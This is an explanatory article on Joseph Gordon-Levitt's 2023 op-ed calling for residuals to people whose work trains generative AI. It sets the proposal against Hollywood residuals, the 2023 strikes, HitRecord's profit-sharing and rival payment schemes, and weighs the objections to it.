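# Joseph Gordon-Levitt's 2023 op-ed on paying people whose work trains AI

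## Residuals, the 2023 strikes and HitRecord before the op-ed

On 26 July 2023 the Washington Post published an op-ed by the American actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who argued that people whose work trains generative AI should receive residuals when the AI earns money. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video from patterns learned from existing examples, called training data. Residuals are a much older practice in film and television, where writers, actors and directors are paid when a production they worked on is reused, under contracts their unions negotiate. His proposal for AI residuals would extend this practice to work reused as training data.

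Gordon-Levitt has acted since he was six, and his films include *Inception* and *Lincoln*. He also writes and directs, so he had worked in both trades that were on strike that July, acting and writing. He founded HitRecord, an online collaborative production company that began sharing its profits with contributors in 2010.

### How residuals work

A writer's or actor's initial fee covers the first release. After that, "any subsequent use of the work generates a residual," as the entertainment lawyer Joshua Edwards put it in the Los Angeles Times' *What are residuals and how do they work?* (2023). For example, a payment is due when a film moves from cinemas to cable or a network series moves to a streaming service.

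Residuals have always come out of collective bargaining, as Brandes points out in *Residuals Without Re-Runs*, and no statute requires them. US copyright law does impose royalties for some other kinds of reuse, such as sound recordings played on services like Pandora. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the directors' guild each negotiate their own terms with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies. Television residuals began in the 1950s. A joint strike of writers and actors in 1960 won actors a share when films aired again on network television, and later contracts expanded the system.

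Residuals have never covered everyone on a production. A writer without a final credit gets none, however much of the shooting script they wrote, according to WGA West's *Residuals Survival Guide* (2025). SAG-AFTRA's terms cover principal performers, including stunt artists and puppeteers, but not background actors.

Some residuals are fixed sums and others are a percentage of what the company takes in. Under the WGA's 2023 contract, a network that reruns a half-hour comedy in prime time owes the credited writer $13,781, and generally the same again for each further prime-time rerun. When a studio licenses a cinema film to Netflix for $2.5 million, the writers' residual is 1.2% of the fee, or $30,000.

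Streaming unsettled this because a series made for Netflix has no reruns to count. It sits in a library for which subscribers pay by the month, and nobody can easily say which title brought in which subscriber. The unions and the studios settled on a formula instead, which WGA East's *High-Budget SVOD Residuals* sets out (SVOD is subscription video on demand):

annual residual = base for the program's length × factor for the size of the service × percentage for the year

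For a one-hour Netflix episode written under the 2017 contract, the writer's first-year residual is $25,663 × 150% × 35% = $13,473, plus $4,715 for use abroad. The 35% rate falls to 20% by the fifth year and to 1.5% from the thirteenth year on, when the writer receives about $577 a year from the domestic service.

The formula doesn't depend on how many people watched, so a hit can pay the same as a dud. The services have been reluctant to release the viewing figures that would let a union argue for more. A former agent told the Los Angeles Times that the streaming companies had tried to "buy out the back end" by paying people more at the start, and said, "You get overpaid for failure and underpaid for success." Residuals exist to avoid such buyouts, which are single payments for the use of a work with no share of later earnings.

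One actor with a minor role in *Jurassic World* told the same newspaper that cable had brought in $1,400 in residuals and streaming $40 over the same period. That is one actor's experience, and some people still do well from residuals. The screenwriter John August, who co-wrote *Aladdin*, published figures showing that its writers earned $331,086 in residuals in one quarter of 2020, including $222,496 from subscription streaming. But *Aladdin* was a cinema release, so its writers received a percentage of receipts, while writers of series made for the streaming services were paid under the fixed formula.

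### The strikes of 2023

The writers struck first, on 2 May 2023, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. On 5 June, nearly 98% of voting SAG-AFTRA members authorized a strike, by the union's own count. The actors' contracts expired on 12 July without a new deal, and TheWrap reported that their strike would begin at midnight on Thursday the 13th. The Nation's *Hollywood's Robot Overlords* put membership at roughly 160,000 for SAG-AFTRA and 11,500 for the WGA, and noted that writers and actors had not struck at the same time for 63 years. When the op-ed ran, the writers had been on strike for twelve weeks and the actors for almost two.

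Much of the dispute was about residuals. The WGA (2023) reported that, as of 1 May, it had asked for a new streaming residual based on viewership, in addition to the fixed one, and that the studios had rejected the proposal and refused to make a counteroffer. SAG-AFTRA wanted casts to share in the revenue their work generated on streaming platforms, which the studios also rejected.

For projects under the guild's contract, the writers demanded a ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts, using its output as source material, and training it on the writers' material. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

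The actors worried more about being copied. SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) called for informed consent and fair compensation whenever a producer made a "digital replica" of a performer or used AI to substantially change a voice, likeness or performance. It also accused the studios of wanting to train new generative AI systems on performances without consent or pay. The letter presents the talks as a mock dialogue between "us" and "them", so this charge is the union's paraphrase of the studios' position. The studios disputed the union's account the next day in AMPTP's *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2023), saying their proposal required a performer's advance, specific consent both to create a digital replica and to use it.

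Training had come up in both disputes, but neither union's published AI demands included a continuing share of the income from a trained model. The writers wanted their scripts kept out of training, and the actors' demand for payment covered replicas and altered performances. A union contract could bind only the companies that signed it, which included Amazon and Apple through the AMPTP but not OpenAI.

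### How HitRecord paid its contributors

HitRecord started in the mid-2000s as a hobby. Gordon-Levitt had quit acting at 19 to go to college and could not get a part when he wanted to return, so he began making his own videos and songs. His brother Dan helped him put them on a small website. They added a message board, and found that visitors were more interested in making things with him and each other than in watching. In 2010 he and a friend, Jared Geller, relaunched the site as a production company at the Sundance Film Festival. He told the Content Marketing Institute in 2017 that he had funded it for three years and that it had been profitable since. He said in the same interview that if someone works on a project that earns money, "that person deserves some of ..."

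HitRecord wrote that principle into its terms. Under the June 2018 version, contributors kept the copyright in each "record" they posted, which could be a piece of writing, a photograph, a video or a recording. Posting a record let every other user alter it and gave the company a non-exclusive right to make money from it. Anyone who built on a record had to credit its maker, and the site listed each item's sources and later remixes, which Gordon-Levitt likened to a family tree. Contributors could delete their records, but any remix or product that already included them stayed. In the terms, the company advised people who hoped to make a living selling photographs to think twice before posting them.

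The money came from outside buyers. HitRecord licensed a television series and published books, but it earned far more from work for brands such as LG and Samsung. HitRecord's staff led these brand projects and used parts made by the community. When a production made a profit, the company kept half, and the contributors whose work appeared in the finished version divided the other half. In an interview with VentureBeat (2019), Gordon-Levitt defended the even split, saying that neither side could have made the production without the other.

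Dividing the contributors' half was the difficult part. The company had tried to devise a standard formula but gave up because every production was different. Instead, staff went through the contributions by hand and proposed an amount for each person; a lead singer would get more than someone shaking a tambourine. They posted the proposal publicly and took comments on every line for about two weeks. Contributors could point out that the staff had forgotten somebody, or that one remix had led to another. The team answered the comments, sometimes changed the amounts, and then paid.

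Contributors could object, but the 2018 terms left the final decision to HitRecord, and HitRecord's *Terms for Including Contributions for Monetized Final Products* (2021) let it accept or reject any suggested change "in its sole discretion." Gordon-Levitt told VentureBeat that the system had never caused any problems. He was speaking as a founder of the company, but the system's openness is a point in its favor. Each contributor could see what everyone else was getting, which few employers would allow.

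Payment worked differently for television, where a production company may wait years for a show to turn a profit, if it ever does. The budget of each episode of *HitRecord on TV* therefore set aside $50,000 for the artists whose work it used, and they were paid whether or not the show succeeded. Over two seasons of eight episodes each, that came to $800,000. The series lost its cable channel when Pivot closed, as Uproxx reported.

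HitRecord's contributors also worked outside the union system. The submission guidelines barred material subject to a collective bargaining agreement, so no guild minimum or rerun rate applied. Apart from money from the television budget, contributors received only a share of any profits.

The payments were small. VentureBeat reported that by June 2019 the company would have paid contributors about $3 million since 2010, including some $375,000 in the latest year, and that the site had 750,000 users. That averages 50 cents per user for the year and $4 for the whole period. Most users presumably never had work in a production that made money, and the figures don't show how many people shared the payments, so the average per paid contributor can't be calculated. If one user in a hundred was paid that year, the average was $50, and if one in a thousand was, it was $500. Split among ten people,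 the year's total would have come to $37,500 each. The first television episode used the work of 426 artists, whose average share of its $50,000 was about $117.

Few people, if any, could have been making a living this way, and the founders did not claim otherwise. "The emphasis isn't money," Geller said. When HitRecord asked its users in a survey what paid work they wanted more of, they said they just wanted to make things.

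The 2019 figures date from when HitRecord was changing course. It had just raised $6.4 million from investors, which ended fifteen years of self-funding according to Built In LA, and had grown from 18 employees to 34. It planned to let anyone start and lead a project, and Geller said earning money from those projects would not be the focus. A later version of HitRecord's terms kept the rules on ownership, remixing and the even split, and came with separate guidelines for "class projects". By 2026, an online journal under the HitRecord name carried Gordon-Levitt's talks about technology. In one of them, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt on AI, Filmmaking, and the Need for Guardrails*, he described the community's films, books and television shows in the past tense. It is unclear whether the company still pays contributors for new productions.

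### What he took from Jaron Lanier

In that talk, given at Sundance in 2026, Gordon-Levitt also described losing his early faith in the technology industry. He said that in 2010 he was as optimistic about social media as a person could be. *Who Owns the Future*, a book by the computer scientist and writer Jaron Lanier, changed his mind. He read it while playing Edward Snowden, who disclosed the US government's mass surveillance programs, because a new printing had an introduction about those disclosures.

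He recalled most fully Lanier's criticism of the social media business model, in which a company gives its product away and charges advertisers, so it has to hold users' attention for as long as possible and then influence them on the advertisers' behalf. In 2019, Gordon-Levitt had objected to the same model over pay, complaining to VentureBeat that people's posts generated revenue for Instagram and that none of it reached them.

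Lanier is also associated with a remedy called data dignity, the idea that people should have a say over their data and be paid for the value it creates. It applies much more widely than residuals, since it doesn't require a union, a production credit or an employer. When the Sundance conversation turned to AI, Gordon-Levitt cited Lanier again and argued that generative AI does not work at all without the human work that goes into it.

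HitRecord was paying contributors in 2010, so he did not get the idea of sharing revenue from this book, whose new introduction discussed Snowden's 2013 disclosures. Lanier seems to have given him a reason to apply the idea to people who never signed up to anything. HitRecord's contributors, by contrast, had posted their work on purpose, under published terms, to a company that knew their names.

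## What the op-ed argued in July 2023

Gordon-Levitt's op-ed came out on a Wednesday under the title "If artificial intelligence uses your work, it should pay you." Currier (2023), a professor at the University of Pittsburgh, listed it that day in a blog post of the same name. TheWrap gave the title as "AI Should Pay Actors and Trainers," so the Post may have changed its headline. This account relies on news reports that quoted or paraphrased the op-ed, and on what Gordon-Levitt said about it on television the same day.

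Gordon-Levitt wrote as a member of both striking unions, according to Project Casting, and pointed to their fight over streaming residuals. He argued that the principle behind that fight applied far beyond Hollywood.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Generative AI produces nothing without training data.
2. People made that data.
3. The people whose jobs AI threatens are the same people who made the data.
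4. Conclusion: those people deserve a share whenever the AI earns money.

He supported the first two steps by describing the software. It "crunches the numbers and spits out new combinations of the data," he wrote, as quoted in an IndieWire report copied in NextGen News Network's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt* (2023). He then compared AI to the Wizard of Oz, who bellows at his visitors to ignore the man behind the curtain. He wrote that AI's curtain hides "the cost of the human labor it took to produce the training data," as quoted in Uproxx's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Is Demanding That The AI Companies Pay Residuals*.

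Gordon-Levitt expected technology and entertainment companies to claim soon that AI could do human-level work for a tiny fraction of the cost. He argued that AI looks that cheap only because the companies don't count the labor that went into the training data.

His main example was an AI that could make a complete feature film at the click of a button, which he said some people in the industry expected fairly soon. Building it would take "a bazillion past movies," as Fox News quoted him, so the people who made those movies would deserve "a substantial piece" of whatever it earned. He extended the argument to doctors, engineers and "pretty much anyone whose work involves a computer." AI could not do their jobs yet, he wrote, but it might before long. On MSNBC's *Morning Joe* that day, he called film and television "sort of a canary in the coal mine."

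### Whether the conclusion follows

The three premises are factual claims. The first is true almost by definition. The second is largely true, though some training data comes from instruments or from other AI models, which were themselves trained on people's work.

The third is looser, and part of it is a forecast. It holds for occupations, because screenwriters as a group wrote the scripts from which an AI might learn to replace screenwriters. It often fails for individuals. A writer who retired in 1990 may have dozens of scripts in the training data but no job to lose, while a recent film-school graduate has a career to lose but no work in the data.

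The op-ed argued both that people deserved to be paid for their work and that residuals could provide "some much-needed economic relief" to those whose jobs AI threatened. A system that pays by contribution would send most of its money to people with large catalogues, whether or not they had lost any work. Gordon-Levitt said on *Morning Joe* that he was very concerned about the camera operators and sound mixers he works with, who are "like family" to him, but a strict copy of the existing residuals system would leave them out.

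The op-ed's conclusion is a moral claim, so it needs a moral premise as well as facts. That premise is roughly that people whose work was necessary to build a product should share in what it earns. Gordon-Levitt came close to saying so on television, where he argued that if an AI has used your work and makes money, "you should get a piece of that money."

Stated that generally, the premise is too strong. An AI company can't train a model without electricity either, and few people would give the power company a share of the revenue. But the power company agreed a price and was paid, while most of the people who made the training data were never offered payment. A more plausible, narrower premise is that a company that makes money from people's work without having agreed a price with them owes them something. Even this is open to dispute, and The Garrison Center's *Almost Everything's Residual,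 But Not Everyone Is Owed Residuals* rejected it outright, arguing that everyone learns from other people's work without paying for it.

The narrower premise supports paying people, but a one-time buyout would satisfy it. Gordon-Levitt argued for a recurring share by comparison with residuals: the people who made a work should keep being paid as long as it earns money. But training is an unusual kind of reuse. A rerun shows a whole, identifiable episode, whereas a film made by an AI need not show any part of the films the AI learned from. A better reason for a recurring share may be that it avoids guessing at a single price when nobody knows, at the time of training, how much the model will earn.

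### What he asked of lawmakers

Gordon-Levitt asked lawmakers to make residuals from AI training data mandatory and to amend intellectual-property law "to make sure those residuals go to the people who deserve them."

Without the second request, the first might achieve little for the people he had in mind, because a studio usually owns the copyright in a film. If the law only required AI companies to pay copyright owners, much of the money could go to Disney or Netflix and never reach those people. By Project Casting's account, he likened the technology companies to the studios, which own the copyrights and profit from what artists create. His complaint covered both, since he did not want "tech giants or any other giants" to profit from AI unless they paid the people behind the training data.

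He didn't expect companies to act on their own, because they had no "incentive" to. He explained why more fully two years later at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. In the transcript, *Your digital self should belong to you* (Gordon-Levitt, 2025), he drew on his time running HitRecord with venture investors. He said a business like that has to put its bottom line ahead of the public good, and if it doesn't, a competitor will. By that reasoning, one AI company paying residuals would bear a cost that its rivals avoided. A law would impose the same cost on all of them, at least within the country that passed it.

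Gordon-Levitt said on *Morning Joe* that "a single labor union" could not address this and that it had to be dealt with in Washington. He was fairly hopeful that it would be. President Biden had just met with seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Gordon-Levitt wanted any AI law Congress passed to cover pay for training data.

He also admitted how hard the scheme would be to run, calling it "a tall order." An AI residuals system would have to do four things:

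- keep track of every piece of training data;
- work out which pieces influenced a particular output, and by how much;
- match each piece to a verified human or group of humans;
- get the money to them.

Gordon-Levitt described the scale as "astronomically huge," with billions of people to keep track of and sums as small as "microcents." He wrote that paying people would require technology that didn't exist yet and new policy from governments that mostly had a poor record of regulating new technology.

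The second task now has its own research field, training data attribution, which develops methods for estimating how much particular training examples influenced a particular output. But his film example doesn't depend on it. In that example, everyone who made one of the past movies deserves a piece whenever the AI makes money, and a list of the movies would be enough to identify them. Attribution is necessary only if payments vary from one output to the next. The op-ed, as quoted, includes both a flat share for being in the training data and a variable share for influence, but it sets no percentage for either.

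### A worked example

The difference between the two ideas is easier to see with numbers. These are invented, purely as an illustration. An AI makes a film that earns $1 million. Half of this goes into a pool for the people behind the training data, the same fraction that HitRecord gave its contributors. The AI learned from 100,000 films, and 200 people worked on each. A worker's payment is then:

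payment = earnings × share for the pool × weight of the film ÷ people who worked on it

If every film counts equally, each has a weight of 1/100,000. Each film receives $5 from the $500,000 pool, and each worker gets 2.5 cents.

Now suppose attribution works, and shows that 100 of the films influenced the new one as much as all the rest combined. Or suppose a single film, perhaps one the new film closely resembles, accounts for a tenth of the influence. The table shows how the same $500,000 would be divided in each case.

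| How the pool is divided | Each film receives | Each worker receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among 100,000 films | $5.00 | 2.5 cents |
| Half to 100 films: each of the 100 | $2,500 | $12.50 |
| Half to 100 films: each of the other 99,900 | $2.50 | 1.25 cents |
| A tenth to one film: that film | $50,000 | $250 |
| A tenth to one film: each of the other 99,999 | $4.50 | 2.25 cents |

Unequal weights can make the payment worth having for a few people without changing the size of the pool. The pool is divided into 20 million shares, one for each person on each film, and the average share is 2.5 cents regardless of the weights. For the average to reach $1,000 a year, the AI's films would have to earn $40 billion a year. People with long careers would receive more than one share, since someone who had worked on 40 of the training films would hold 40. If only ten credited people per film qualified,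 an equal split would give them 50 cents each per film, and the other 190 would get nothing.

Such small sums may not be worth sending. If each payment cost three cents to process, 20 million of them would cost $600,000, which is more than the pool. HitRecord had the same problem on a much smaller scale. Under its 2018 terms, it paid nothing until a production's pool reached $500 and a contributor's own balance reached $5, because otherwise the cost of distributing the money could have used it up. Smaller balances carried over to the next half-year. A worker receiving 2.5 cents per AI film would reach HitRecord's $5 minimum after 200 films, which might not take long on a popular AI service. Letting balances build up would therefore deal with the processing cost, though each check would still be for only $5.

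The example also assumes that the pool comes from the film's earnings. The op-ed referred to revenue that the AI yields, which could be a much smaller amount. If the filmmakers paid $20 for a month's use of the AI, the AI company received only $20, even if the film made $1 million. Half of $20, divided into 20 million shares, is 50 millionths of a cent each, so "microcents" is a fair description. With a flat share, it would make sense to pool all the company's subscriptions for the year, but the choice between the AI company's revenue and its customers' revenue would still matter more than any choice of weights.

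### How far HitRecord is a model

At Web Summit in Lisbon, he argued that the revenue from customers should be shared, and he used HitRecord to explain why. The news reports on the 2023 op-ed do not quote it on HitRecord, so he may have made the comparison only later. When the interviewer asked him where the line lay between inspiration, appropriation and exploitation, he said he was "a big fan" of remixing and did not object to anyone using his work, since that is how the creative process works. But he said people who make money from it should share that money, as HitRecord did when one of its productions was profitable.

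Gordon-Levitt gave the example of two 15-year-olds in Mumbai who use AI to make a film in their bedroom that looks as good as *The Avengers*. He welcomed this, but argued that if the film made money, they should share it with the people whose work went into the AI. He thought this rule would protect the teenagers too, because an AI company could otherwise run their successful film through its model and pay them nothing.

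The principle is consistent, but the protection is weak, judging by the numbers above. Teenagers whose film earned $1 million would give up $500,000. Once their film had joined 100,000 others in the training data, an even split would bring them about $5, or $2.50 each, whenever an AI film earned $1 million. They would get more under unequal weights if later films borrowed heavily from theirs. Gordon-Levitt was answering the charge that he wanted to preserve the Hollywood status quo, yet under an even split most of the teenagers' $500,000 would go to people who had already made films.

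HitRecord also had its contributors' consent, since they posted their work for others to remix. Most people whose films, articles or photographs became training data had no such choice. In the quoted parts of the op-ed, Gordon-Levitt asked for them to be paid but not for a right to refuse, whereas the writers' union wanted its members' scripts kept out of training altogether. By the time of Web Summit, he had added that AI companies should ask for permission as well as give credit and compensation. Still, HitRecord's contributors could not pull a drawing out of a remix that already used it, and someone whose work is already in a trained model is in much the same position.

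In 2015, Gordon-Levitt told Graden in *Brian Graden's Interview with Joseph Gordon-Levitt Part 5* how HitRecord had paid for a three-minute film with 105 individual contributions. A small staff can deal with 105 names, and HitRecord had an easy way to find the payees. Under its 2018 terms, contributors had to supply a legal name, an address and tax details before they could collect. Anyone who failed to do so within three years lost the money, which went toward paying contributors to later projects. An AI residuals system would start with works whose makers may be dead or anonymous, or may not know that an AI learned from their work. What happens to their shares could be a large question, and the op-ed only hints at it with the phrase "verified human".

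The comparison with HitRecord is weakest on tracing contributions. HitRecord paid only for work in the finished production, and remixers had to credit their sources, so staff could identify where a drawing appeared. The company also warned in its terms that, with so many users, similar or even identical ideas were likely to turn up, and that contributors would not be paid when it made money from someone else's version.

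That case comes up constantly with generative AI. An AI-made film might be influenced by thousands of earlier films without containing a frame from any of them. Applied literally, HitRecord's own rule would pay the makers of those films nothing, or would pay only the few whose work the AI had visibly copied. Gordon-Levitt is therefore asking AI companies for more than HitRecord gave its contributors, because his proposal replaces payment for inclusion with payment for influence. His practice at HitRecord can't justify that change, though the change may still be right, because a company that copies millions of works on purpose is in a very different position from two HitRecord users who happened to draw the same thing.

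Lastly, people decided the split at HitRecord. "There is no formula for this," Gordon-Levitt told Graden; the staff had to ask what percentage of the short film a little illustration accounted for. The process was not very democratic, since the terms allowed the committee that made the final decision to consist of one person, but contributors who felt undervalued could make their case to somebody who had looked at their work. For the film in the worked example, spending one minute reviewing each of the 20 million shares would take 167 people a year of full-time work. AI residuals would therefore have to rely on a formula, which HitRecord could not find for a hundred or so contributors.

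## How the op-ed was received, and the main objections

Most press coverage of the op-ed repeated Gordon-Levitt's argument without testing it. Uproxx openly sided with him, calling the piece "scathing" and hoping that requiring payment for the work AI "steals" might stop it from taking people's jobs completely. Fox News was largely neutral. It quoted at length his admissions about how difficult his proposal would be, then turned to other actors' complaints about AI and television writers' anger over a Netflix AI job paying up to $900,000.

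On *Morning Joe*, Gordon-Levitt called film an early warning for other industries and said pay for training data was a matter for Washington. He also spoke up for IATSE, the film crews' union, which was not on strike but had many members out of work because of the strikes. He predicted that AI-made films would "soon enough" be indistinguishable from human ones, TheWrap reported. In August he discussed the proposal again on Liv Boeree's podcast, for nearly 13 minutes according to the chapter list on Upcarta.

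Unions, economists and copyright scholars were already debating pay for training data, but none of them seems to have published a reply to Gordon-Levitt's op-ed. The only direct rebuttal appears to be by Thomas Knapp, who directs the Garrison Center, a libertarian outlet.

### Whether a machine's learning creates a debt

Knapp's reply, published by The Garrison Center, began with the word "residuals," which he said refers to a specific benefit that unions negotiate with production companies, not a general principle that applies whenever one person learns from another. He then argued that nearly everything people do relies on knowledge that others left behind. Drivers don't pay the estate of whoever invented the wheel, he wrote, and screenwriters don't pay Shakespeare's descendants when they borrow his plots. Gordon-Levitt presumably learned from many teachers and friends, almost none of whom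 collect residuals on *Inception*. Knapp saw no difference, in terms of money owed, between an AI learning from great writing and performances and Gordon-Levitt doing the same, so he concluded that AI companies owed nothing.

Knapp is right that residuals come from bargaining, but this only rebuts the claim that people already have a right to them. Gordon-Levitt was asking for a new law, and Congress has required payment for reuse before. In *Consent and Compensation*, law professors Pasquale and Sun (2024) cite the licenses that let cable systems use copyrighted works without permission if they pay, and a 1992 levy on digital audio recorders. The wheel and Shakespeare are also weaker examples than they look, because patents and copyrights expire. Anyone can copy and sell Shakespeare's plays without paying his heirs, but a screenplay from 2015 is still under copyright.

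His last point is harder to answer, and others shared it. *Stop Rushing To Copyright As A Tool To ‘Solve’ The Problems*, a Techdirt blog post from the same summer, called training "the equivalent of learning from" a work, which nobody considers copyright infringement when a person does it.

The best reply is that AI companies do things that a person studying films does not, whether or not machines really learn. Pasquale and Sun supply most of the evidence for this. An actor can watch only so many films and take only so many roles. Books3, a dataset that Meta and others used for training, contained nearly 200,000 books, and a trained model can serve millions of customers at once.

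AI companies also copy whole works to assemble training data, which someone watching a film doesn't do. Copying can require payment even when its purpose is human learning. In 1994, a federal appeals court held that Texaco's photocopying of journal articles for its scientists was not fair use, the US legal doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission or payment. AI output can contain copied material too. One study found that the image generator Stable Diffusion copied from its training data about 1.88% of the time.

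Unlike search engines, which copy works but send people to the originals, generative AI tends to offer a substitute. It may therefore take customers from the people whose work built it. Pasquale and Sun compare this to unjust enrichment, a doctrine against keeping a benefit gained unfairly at someone else's expense.

This reply has gaps. People often compete with those they learned from, and a young actor who wins parts from an older one owes nothing for studying the older actor's films. Scale is a matter of degree, and it is unclear where the line would fall. Copying is the clearest difference, but audiences never see the copies made for training, and Pasquale and Sun concede that courts are more likely to excuse those than copies in the output. In *Rewriting copyright law to combat AI won’t protect creators*, the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow argued that training plainly does not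 infringe copyright under the law. He treated the moral question separately, though, and on balance opposed AI art.

Gordon-Levitt could accept Doctorow's reading of the law because he wanted to change the law. The reply refutes Knapp's claim that there is no difference between the two kinds of learning, but it doesn't prove that the difference justifies recurring payments for as long as the AI earns money.

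### Who would get the money

Someone who agrees that people should be paid when their work trains AI may still doubt that copyright law would get the money to them. SAG-AFTRA told members in its *FAQs on AI* that an actor's employer "legally owns all materials created from your work on a motion picture," and that residuals are "bargained exceptions to the employer's legal rights." *Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes the same split between owners and creators at newspapers. If the New York Times won its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, it could sell its articles for training, but its contracts with the journalists who wrote them would stay the same.

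On his blog Pluralistic, Doctorow argued that creators' earnings depend on the structure of the market, which has four big studios and five big publishers, rather than on the scope of copyright. He compares giving creators more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies will also take. The digital-rights group EFF repeated the comparison in its comments to the US Copyright Office on AI.

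Pasquale and Sun give a reason to think this is too pessimistic. The price creators get for their copyrights depends partly on what those copyrights are worth to the buyer, so a right to income from AI should raise that price. But this helps only with future sales, and the writers of existing films have already sold their copyrights.

The amendment Gordon-Levitt asked for was meant to get around this by sending the money to the workers, whoever owned the copyright. The 1992 levy is a precedent, since some of its proceeds went to artists.

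Much would depend on whether workers could sign their share away, which the quoted parts of the op-ed don't address. If they could, studios might make that a condition of employment, just as they may refuse to hire an actor who won't consent to a digital replica. If they couldn't, studios might still offer lower fees for new work, at least down to the union minimum. But studios can't lower the fees they already paid for the old films AI has learned from.

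### What the unions won

Residuals had come from collective bargaining, which offered another way to get writers and actors paid for AI training even though the studios owned the work. But neither of the contracts that ended the 2023 strikes gave them a recurring share of the income from trained models.

After a 148-day strike, the writers dropped their demand for a ban on AI training and settled for a sentence reserving their union's right to argue that such training violates the contract or other law, as WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains. In the contract, both sides also agreed that the law on generative AI was uncertain and reserved their rights, according to Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. The studios therefore conceded nothing on training, but they agreed to meet the union at least twice a year, if it asked, to discuss their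 use of AI.

The writers' stronger AI terms protected their pay for new work. For example, a company can't give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay them only a rewrite fee, because the contract treats them as the first writer.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA (2023), announced that its members had ratified their contract on 5 December with 78% in favor. In its FAQs, the union admitted that no guild had won a ban on training or even a right of consent. The directors' agreement did not address the subject. SAG-AFTRA said it had kept the same right as the writers to challenge training, although its contract contained no wording on this. It said it might return to the question after the courts and the Copyright Office had considered it.

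Actors won payment for digital replicas. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*, the producer pays for the days the actor would have needed to film the scenes in person, at the actor's own daily rate or the minimum, whichever is higher. This compensates a known person for a particular appearance. But a model trained on thousands of performances could generate what the contract calls a synthetic performer, a character who resembles no actual actor.

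According to Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract* (2023), a producer who uses a synthetic performer in a role for which they would have hired someone must notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any." This is the closest that either contract came to AI residuals, but it is not very close, because the duty to bargain is triggered by replacing an actor rather than by training a model. SAG-AFTRA also had not yet worked out who would receive the money.

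### Two other ways to pay

Some people thought creators could make their own arrangements. Techdirt praised the musician Grimes, who let anyone use an AI version of her voice in exchange for half the revenue. One of the blog's readers then asked how a song with ten such voices could pay out 500% of its earnings. A model trained on thousands of people's work has the same problem, and a single fixed pool would solve it.

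Two proposals from the period would have created such a pool by law. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2023), published in Politico four weeks before the op-ed, proposed an "AI Dividend" modeled on the yearly share that Alaska pays every resident from its oil fund. Pasquale and Sun proposed a levy on AI companies, with a limited right to opt out.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Records needed |
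|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dividend (Raghavan and Schneier) | Large technology companies, for each word or image their AI produces | Every US resident, in equal shares | Amount of output only |
| Levy (Pasquale and Sun) | AI companies that use unlicensed works, with little or no charge for small ones | Owners of the copyrights in those works | Which works each company used |
| AI residuals (Gordon-Levitt) | Companies that earn money from AI | The people whose work trained it | Which works trained the AI, who made them and perhaps how much each influenced an output |

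Raghavan and Schneier argued against tracking contributions because working out who contributed to which words would be difficult and invasive. They also argued that paying people in proportion to what they create would encourage them to produce "endless drivel," or get an AI to do it. AI residuals could have the same effect if new material kept qualifying for payment. An equal dividend would also reach camera operators and recent graduates who have lost work to AI but contributed little to it. However, a screenwriter with 40 scripts in the training data would get no more than anyone else.

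The numbers in *The AI Dividend*, published on Schneier on Security, are less convincing. *The AI Dividend* suggested a fee of $0.001 per word, which was expected to pay each person a couple of hundred dollars a year. If text alone had to raise $200, AI would need to produce 200,000 words a year for every resident, or about 550 a day. A reader commented that OpenAI was then charging $0.002 for roughly 750 words from one of its cheaper models. The fee on those words would have been $0.75, or 375 times the price. Customers would surely have bought far fewer words, so the dividend might never have reached the expected amount.

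A fee set as a share of revenue avoids this, because it falls when prices fall. In one of Pasquale and Sun's examples, a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue pays 5%, or $500 million. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson had predicted that individual payments would be very modest. In response, Pasquale and Sun calculated that a one-time levy of $5 million on OpenAI would come to at least $25 for each book in Books3.

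The sums look good for books because there are so few of them. Image datasets contain billions of pictures, and $500 million divided among two billion works is 25 cents each. Pasquale and Sun argued that the levy would be justified even if the payments were trivial, since it would take money from companies that had used other people's work without permission. Even if they are right, payments that small wouldn't help an out-of-work actor.

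Pasquale and Sun's levy would require a list of the works used, but no measure of each work's influence. They thought equal payments per work, within broad categories, would be easiest to run, but left the method of distribution to later research. Copyright owners could opt out only after documenting that the AI had produced an infringing copy of their work. Pasquale and Sun assumed, for simplicity, that authors own their copyrights. In film, studios usually own them, so the levy would pay the studios unless Congress added something like Gordon-Levitt's amendment.

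*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a tax on AI profits could raise money for creators but might do little to change how companies collect data, and that exemptions for companies that pay creators would give them a more direct reason to change. Under Pasquale and Sun's proposal, a company that had licensed everything it used would be exempt from the levy.

### Whether payment would protect jobs

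Payment may not slow the loss of jobs, contrary to Uproxx's hope. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) modeled a platform like Shutterstock, which sells photographers' pictures alongside images from an AI trained on them. In their model, if the platform pays only for sales, a photographer who sells nothing has no reason to stay, and she takes her data when she leaves. The platform therefore keeps human-made pictures cheap enough to sell. If it must also share the AI's revenue, that payment can persuade her to stay even when her pictures don't sell, so the platform no longer needs to keep them cheap to keep her data.

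Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying on the platform costs a photographer $5 a month, the AI earns $40, and two photographers split half of that. Each gets $10, so even a photographer who sells nothing will stay. The platform can then raise the price of human-made pictures and push customers toward the AI. In the model, the weaker of two creators loses all her sales even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before. Both creators end up with more money, but consumers are worse off.

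The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. Photographers who upload new pictures every month can do this to some extent, but the writer of a 1995 film cannot, so refusing to pay that writer would not protect any jobs. The model's warning applies better to new work, where an AI residuals law could raise people's income but reduce the number of jobs. That income could still provide the "economic relief" Gordon-Levitt wanted, even for people who never got their jobs back.

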